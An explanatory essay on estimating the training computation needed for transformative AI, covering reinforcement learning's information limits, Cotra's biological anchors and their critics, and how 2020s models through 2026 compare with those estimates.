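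The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. Designers can raise it by giving partial credit or checking each step of a solution, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The agent's observations also carry information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that the best policy for a world with n states and m actions contains exactly n × log2(m) bits of information about that world, if every set of rules for moving between states is equally likely beforehand. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, this is 2,000 bits. An agent that learned only from pass-or-fail rewards would need at least 2,000 episodes to acquire them, while one that could see where its actions led would get up to 10 bits at every step.

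### What pre-training changes

Critics of these calculations point out that reinforcement learning works much better on language models than the count of bits suggests. Millidge (2026) reports in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that models often improve strongly in as few as ten training steps. At R1-Zero's 512 episodes per step, the rewards from ten steps carry at most about 5,000 bits.

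Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training concern things irrelevant to the task, whereas a reward concerns success itself. Ord had conceded something similar, giving the exact wording of a hasty discussion-board comment as an example of information with little value. Millidge also compares reinforcement learning with training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts. The second method provides a signal on every token but works less well, so something besides the number of bits must matter too.

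A few bits are enough only if the model is already almost able to do the task. Suppose an agent has learned enough from other people's locks to choose the right button 80% of the time. It then gets all 20 presses right in 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of its attempts, so it needs 87 attempts on average to open the lock. With a 50% chance at each press it needs about a million attempts, and with no knowledge it needs 10^20. Pre-training can therefore make an infeasible search short by modestly improving the agent's accuracy at each step.

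After that, reward largely selects among abilities the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that selecting one of N finished candidates adds at most log2(N) bits of information about what counts as correct, so picking the best of eight training runs adds at most three bits. The chosen run may still score far better than the others.

Developers use this dependence. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how the software company Cursor continued pre-training a coding model before rewarding it, and found that better text prediction led to better results from reinforcement learning. Millidge describes a stage called mid-training, in which developers show the model examples of the behaviour they intend to reward, so that at least some of its attempts succeed.

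Repeated selection can still lead to new abilities, since each success brings harder problems within reach. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they could not do before, however much thinking time they had. But Millidge doubts that rewards could teach a model language from nothing, because learning language takes far too many bits of information. The computation needed for the route practised since 2024 therefore includes pre-training, which made up about 96% of the total for R1-Zero.

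### Measured returns

R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours come to about 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, if the chips ran at 5% to 20% of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning has since grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Cursor had used more computation for one model's later training than for its pre-training.

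The total computation can still be moderate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, but the company's largest models may have exceeded it.

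Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional reinforcement learning achieves. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the computation C increases:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the score where the curve levels off, C_mid is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. If B is 1, the model achieves 90% of the possible gain at 9 times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

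The plateau depends on the method, however. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised A from 52% to 61%. It is also unclear whether there is a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, with computation on a logarithmic scale, its training runs fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line that never levels off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single law that held throughout training in the video game Craftax, and argues that arbitrary tasks need not have one. Nobody can therefore estimate the computation required for general intelligence by extending such a curve.

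In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the forum version, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he infers that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the evidence is limited. Ord read the slopes off OpenAI charts with no numbers on the computation axis, and a better algorithm can more than double the slope. A shortage of bits of information also doesn't explain poor returns by itself. If every gain required 10,000 times more computation than in pre-training, the curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale.

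Other measurements suggest that reinforcement learning has worked well so far. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a model's error in predicting text is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds to it. In *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the Japanese site oaoage lists figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times more pre-training than GPT-4, scores 137, while o3 scores 149 despite being worse at predicting text. Part of the advantage of o1 and o3 comes from reasoning longer before they answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed when reasoning models appeared in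 2024, as Anthropic's did in late 2025.

### One human lifetime

Cotra's biological anchors include one that is much smaller than evolution, namely the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. With Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, it is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A billion seconds is about 32 years. The largest AI clusters of 2025 could in theory do this much computation in less than three hours. Over the same 32 years, Carlsmith's wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

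The actual requirements could be lower than any of these figures. The speed is an estimate of what would be enough to match a brain, and a better learning method might need fewer operations or less experience. People also spend about a third of those years asleep and much of the rest doing things they already know how to do.

The lifetime estimate is an upper bound only for a learner that starts with what a newborn has. If the functional genome holds a third as many bits as a lifetime's memories, then a quarter of an adult's information is inherited, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to find it. The inherited part may also matter out of proportion to its size, because it determines how the brain learns. If engineers had to find it by selection and tested each candidate for twenty years, they would need at least 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP under the earlier assumptions about evolutionary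 search, or 160 million times the lifetime estimate.

A person can learn a simple Atari game in minutes, while an agent that starts with no knowledge needs an enormous amount of play. Millidge attributes this difference to the person's prior knowledge of how to see and act, which means they only have to adjust slightly, as a pre-trained language model does.

A human lifetime is also a poor example of learning from reward. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person remembers 1.5 × 10^9 bits, which is about one bit per waking second over 70 years. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least one reward every waking second. Pleasure and pain are much rarer than that, so people must get most of their information by watching and listening, which is closer to pre-training than to reinforcement learning.

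### Is reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from an agent trying to maximise reward. A squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and keep other squirrels from stealing them. In a rich enough world, a single simple goal could therefore require perception, memory and social skill. Harwood and colleagues' theorem gives this some support, because it implies that the best policy for any goal has to contain information about the world. But Silver and colleagues explicitly gave no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need.

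In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI will soon learn mostly from its own actions, because human data are running out and cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They suggested basing rewards on real-world measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. One of their examples, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

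Sceptics can also cite AlphaProof, because it did not start from scratch. In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, because a reward supplies so few bits of information. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver's group that a single number cannot properly represent several conflicting goals, such as getting a job done and keeping people safe. Ord doubts that reinforcement learning gives agents broad abilities. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at Go or at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

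Evolution is the strongest case for the claim that reward is enough in principle, because natural selection produced humans by selecting only for reproductive success. Cotra estimates that this took 10^41 FLOP, so the claim could be correct even if nobody ever has enough computation to rely on reward alone.

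## Have AI safety researchers combined the routes in one estimate?

By September 2020, an AI safety researcher had combined several routes in one estimate. Cotra's draft report on biological anchors merges six anchors into a single probability distribution for the computation needed to train transformative AI. It is also the source of the 10^41 FLOP figure for evolution and the 10^24 figure for a human lifetime. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra about the report, appeared the following May. By mid-2021, safety researchers had a best guess with very wide margins and arguments for some upper bounds, but nobody had proved a lower bound.

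### What Cotra estimated

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, this involves estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and, separately, when someone could pay for that much.

Holding the methods fixed matters because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to work out a design, so the estimate covers methods close to those of 2020, not everything anyone might ever invent. Within that limit, Cotra estimated the least computation that would be enough by any route. Each anchor is a hypothesis about where this minimum lies, and its weight is the probability that the hypothesis is roughly right. The result is a probability distribution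 for the minimum, which is much weaker than a proof that the minimum is at least a certain value.

The six anchors do not include mind uploading. Every anchor except evolution uses Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, but only to help estimate how large a trained model would have to be or how much computation a lifetime of learning takes.

### Training a network the size of a brain

Three of the anchors assume that developers train an ordinary neural network of about the brain's size. They use the formula

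training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast its chips are. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model has to learn from, each H subjective seconds long.

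Cotra's central value for F is 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than the brain's. To get P, Cotra noted that existing networks perform roughly 1 to 100 operations per parameter per run, and that a model working at human speed would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s. Dividing F by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

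For K and α, Cotra used theory and measurements from existing systems, and a worked example in the report sets them at 1,700 and 0.8. Because α is below 1, a network with ten times as many parameters needs only about six times as much data. The brain-sized network needs

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points.

If each data point takes 8.8 subjective hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the total is

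10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

The model would go through about 660 billion years of experience. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language summary of the report, estimates that such a training run would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Cotra's median for this case is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a seventh of the product of the central values. Cotra combined a probability distribution for each factor instead of multiplying single numbers, which probably explains the difference. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about H.

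### How long is the horizon?

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* credits Cotra with the first discussion of horizon length that its authors know of. Cotra defined it as the average amount of data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon may be a single word for a model that predicts text, but years of work for one that manages research projects.

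Cotra considered every horizon from one subjective second to several years plausible. Since total training compute is proportional to the horizon, this uncertainty alone spreads the estimate over about eight orders of magnitude.

The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learned. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, and that researchers were unlikely to write such an efficient learning method by hand, so training would have to produce it, a process called meta-learning. Animals probably got their ability to learn quickly from natural selection, which acted over whole generations lasting months or years.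 If engineers likewise had to watch two similar models learn for months to tell which learned better, every data point would be months long.

There are several ways to shorten the wait for feedback. People can reward a model immediately for behaviour that pays off later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. They can also split a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those. A long-range lesson may also be simple. In Cotra's example, an agent with a complicated body earns a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes a lot of practice, but each attempt gives feedback quickly, while learning to keep going left takes only a few long attempts. Something similar may have happened in the video game Dota, where games last about 20 minutes. OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent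 fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

When training mixes short and long lessons, the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose there are ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder to the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer. Nobody knew which share was more realistic, or whether the data would follow such a pattern.

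### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra dealt with this by dividing the possible horizons into three ranges and treating each as a separate anchor. The table gives the report's own medians and weights.

| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
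| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, and 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

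Some summaries of the report give different numbers. Epoch AI's, for instance, assigns 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

The lifetime median is far above the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years. Cotra first raised that figure by a factor of about 1,000, partly because existing models needed much more data than a person sees. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another reason was that training a model is more like manufacturing a brain than running one. A comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts suggested that people typically need 1,000 to 100,000 times more resources than nature does to manufacture something.

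The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but assumes only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome. The idea, close to Zador's, is that evolution searched through short genomes instead of whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly invent such a compact design. An ordinary network performs up to about 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, whereas this one would perform millions. Cotra found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long horizons.

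Cotra tested the genome anchor on a hypothetical model that masters an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour. She assumed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The neural-network formula then gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training, which would have cost $200 million in 2020 and could explain why nobody had trained such a model. With one data point for each byte of a mouse's genome, the total would be only 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or less than $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning but had not come close to this ability, which suggested that the genome figure was too low.

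David Roodman, who reviewed an earlier draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its ecumenical approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, an online discussion. If the anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, Bayesian statistics would combine them into a narrower distribution between them. For example, two equally uncertain measurements of 10^31 and 10^38 would give about 3 × 10^34. Cotra instead took a weighted sum of the distributions, which keeps each anchor's estimate possible. This is the better method if the anchors are rival hypotheses, because evidence that the horizon is either seconds or years is not evidence that it is hours. But the result then depends directly on the weights, which Cotra acknowledged rest on intuitions that differ from person to person.

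The choice of weights may not matter much. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel each other out, so keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

### A floor from the market and a ceiling from evolution

The lowest anchors originally implied some chance that a transformative model could be trained with an amount of computation companies could already afford. Training AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a budget like that, or even one many times larger, were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least something with a huge economic effect.

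Cotra set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to zero and left probabilities above 10^27 FLOP unchanged. Between these points, the discount shrinks steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP keeps half of its original probability. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others'. It also raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

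This cut-off is the closest thing to a lower bound in the estimate, but it rests on the economic assumption that companies would have recognised the opportunity and taken it, not on a theorem. Companies might have had enough computing power but lacked an idea, although Cotra's question excludes ideas that take more than a few years to find. The cut-off is also temporary, because Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the requirement in later years, possibly to less than 10^23 FLOP.

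The evolution anchor is the upper bound, though Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement is higher. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might put the chance near one third. That much compute might not be enough if training got stuck in a poor solution, however long it ran, or if the model had to be far larger than a brain. If even the evolution anchor was too low, Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

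### Bounding dates

Cotra projected three trends to convert computation requirements into dates. According to Epoch AI, she projected that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, which turned out to be much too slow, and that computing prices would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

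Other reasonable inputs gave very different forecasts. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's probabilities for 2036 as 2% with conservative assumptions, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive assumptions. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast was little more than an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of computation, even enough to re-run evolution.

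Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms but still found the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would create transformative AI in one enormous run of trial and error.

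Karnofsky argued that the method could limit the range of reasonable opinions. If the projections held, by 2060 developers would be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to remove other obstacles. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by then at 50%, and had trouble understanding anyone who put it below 25% or above 75%. For transformative AI by 2100, Karnofsky's estimate was two in three, with a defensible range from one third to about 90%. For 2036, Karnofsky thought anything from 10% to 50% was defensible.

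The argument about late dates gives an upper bound based on a single route, brute force, since a cleverer method could only make the date earlier. Epoch AI calls this date a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because brute force might not work.

The limit on early dates has much less support. Karnofsky pointed out that if long-horizon training runs are necessary, there would hardly be enough computing power by 2036. But a new kind of AI might not need such runs, and he answered only that there was no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

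Some readers who accepted the ceiling thought Karnofsky and Cotra had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They argued that if the long-horizon figure is a ceiling, and perhaps the medium-horizon figure too, then a forecast centred on 2050 is predictably too late. Others replied that the evolution figure was too large to constrain the date much. Karnofsky disagreed, because the evolution anchor alone gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

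### Does biology constrain engineers?

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is an imaginary conversation with several generations of forecasters, beginning with Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

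According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but nobody could plot the other two. He argued that measurements of the brain do not help, because an engineered mind will use computation in a completely different way. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, and Yudkowsky considered predictions based on the brain's number of operations no better. They seem more convincing only because people know how brains and chips use energy, but not how brains and future AIs use computation.

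Yudkowsky did think the direction of the error was predictable. As knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known method of building a mind needs less computation, so an estimate that assumes today's method will usually be too high. Cotra's model includes steady algorithmic progress that halves the computation required every two to three years, or reduces it by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could represent the invention of new methods. If it could, researchers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using 50 times as much computation. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

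The essay also argues that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, so the brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a task it completes in a moment, and it relies on vast numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps every second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the jobs in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't keep up with a fast sequential one when each step needs the result of the previous one. Some tasks that take a brain many operations should therefore take a chip few. Yudkowsky also cited the brain's waste of energy, but that concerns the energy per operation and does not show that the brain performs unnecessary operations.

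Karnofsky replied that Cotra had never claimed deep learning would be the method that succeeded, as Yudkowsky's attack supposed. Her estimate assumed only that deep learning offered one path, and that developers would take a more efficient one if they found it. Karnofsky also defended the comparison with the brain, arguing that AI performance had improved systematically with computation, and that machines had begun to see and to recognise speech at about the time their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If performance had tracked electrical power in the same way, he said, a forecast from watts would have been worth making. Karnofsky, who expected transformative AI around 2060, thought Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 looked impressively close, and said it should look even closer to Yudkowsky, who expected transformative AI sooner.

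The two sides hardly disagree about a lower bound. Yudkowsky's argument implies that biology sets no minimum on what engineers need, and Cotra's method does not depend on one. They disagree mainly about the upper bound. Yudkowsky pointed out that this bound assumes the brute-force path would work at all. Moravec could also have called the brain's speed a soft upper bound, and it would have failed on the same assumption, because having enough operations is no use without a program that works. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design would probably be enough. Experiments with larger networks could settle this question, which neither of them could settle by argument.

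### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra's trends continue at the same pace no matter how capable AI becomes. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. That progress makes larger training runs affordable, and those runs produce AI that can do more of the research. For example, if algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years and AI doubles the pace of research, the next doubling takes 15 months.

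According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The size of this shift depends on how much more training computation it takes to automate all cognitive work than to automate a useful part of it. Much like Cotra's model, Davidson's takes the computation required for AGI as an input, so it changes when developers reach that requirement but provides no new bound on it.

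### A ceiling from imitation

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method in 2023 that needs no figures from biology. They called it the direct approach. It starts from the fact that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as the model grows. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to their language models:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

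L is the average error per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the model's excess error, ε, and shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

The excess error also determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely a person, and how likely the model, would be to write each possible next token. The judge reads a text by a person, starting with even odds on who wrote it, and adjusts the odds after every token. On average, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by ε per token, so reaching odds of 9 to 1 takes about

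ln 9 / ε ≈ 2.2 / ε tokens.

With an excess error of 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

The direct approach runs this calculation backwards. Suppose a research paper is 10,000 tokens long. If a judge still cannot tell the model's papers from those of scientists after reading that much, the model can apparently do everything needed to write a scientific paper. An ideal judge would need 10,000 tokens to tell them apart if ε were 0.00022. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With the best balance between N and D, the formula gives about 4 × 10^43 FLOP for this ε, which is more than the evolution anchor.

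Real people are much worse judges, so the method includes a factor for how much more text they need. If that factor is 50 (an invented figure), ε can be as high as 0.011, and the requirement falls to 3 × 10^32 FLOP, between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians. The requirement falls so far because halving the excess error takes about 90 times more computation.

Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as an upper bound. A model might do excellent research even if its style identified it as a model after one page, and a different training method, such as rewarding the model for correct results, might produce that ability with less computation. For these reasons, the method cannot provide a lower bound.

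The ceiling of 3 × 10^32 FLOP also assumes that the curve continues for more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest model behind DeepMind's formula, which took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. The same calculation requires about 1.8 × 10^17 training tokens, some 12,000 times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train the model behind R1-Zero. A scientific paper also records only part of the work, so a model could learn to write convincing reports of experiments without being able to choose or carry out an experiment that discovers something new, unless the judge is also allowed to check whether the results are true.

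## Do the AI systems already built set a ceiling or a floor?

Between 2020 and 2026, AI companies increased the computation in their largest training runs about 10,000-fold, so we can now compare Cotra's estimates with existing models. Like any working system, a trained model sets a ceiling on the computation its abilities require but no floor, and developers have repeatedly achieved the same abilities with less. The lack of a floor matters for policy because proposals to cap the size of training runs assume that nobody can build dangerous AI below the cap.

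### From 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) describes Epoch AI's two main methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The other multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI infers the computation from test scores. When it tried this on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

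The highest published estimate of training compute is nearly 10^27 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018, less than a fifty-millionth as much. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. That is consistent with the compute estimate, since 100,000 GPUs each sustaining an assumed 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

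The table places some of these models among the biological estimates.

| Model or estimate | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 |
| A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after adjustments | 10^28 |
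| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10^41 |

GPT-4's training compute was about 20 times the unadjusted lifetime figure, and GPT-6 Astra's was almost 1,000 times that figure. All of Cotra's medians are still higher than the compute used in any known training run. However, those medians assume 2020 methods, which have since been improved. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, they improved about 730-fold over six years, and matching GPT-6 Astra with 2020 methods would have taken roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP. That is well above the lifetime median and about one-fourteenth of the short-horizon median.

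### What the largest models can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. Most of the tasks involve software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

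The models are less reliable on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. In the same month Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

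Existing AI systems set a ceiling of about 10^27 FLOP on solving research-level mathematics problems of the FrontierMath kind, but they don't yet set one on matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a model of Astra's size qualified as an AGI, it would lower the ceiling by 14 orders of magnitude from the evolution figure, and the new ceiling wouldn't depend on assumptions about nematodes or luck.

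Another of Astra's scores, on ARC-AGI-3, allows a rough check on Cotra's method. Cotra considered a hypothetical model that masters an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the neural-network formula, or 2.7 × 10^23 if the size of the genome sets the amount of data. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it. The compute used to train Astra is therefore a ceiling on the compute needed for something close to the ability Cotra had in mind. But that ceiling is far above both figures, and most of the training presumably went into other abilities, so we can't tell from the score which figure was closer.

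The failures don't help find a floor either. One company's method, using nearly 10^27 FLOP, did not produce a model that can do most freelance work, but a different method might produce one with a hundredth of that compute.

The computation used to train an existing system is a ceiling on what its abilities require, and later systems can lower it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, released months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training. If so, GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP was not the minimum for its level of ability. A large total can also reflect waste. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude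 Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements the other companies had made.

These totals are incomplete even as ceilings because they cover only the final training run. They exclude the smaller experiments that companies spend heavily on to find out which methods work, and the human effort that produced the training text. They also exclude the compute used to run the model, although a reasoning model's score depends partly on how long it reasons before answering. So 10^27 FLOP was enough for a company that already had the method and the data, and was willing to pay for long answers.

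### Why Cotra's forecast came out late

In a February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks about twenty years too late. He draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's later model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

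Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Roughly three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which became about 3 times more efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. The rest came from smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring that companies would train models for longer. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

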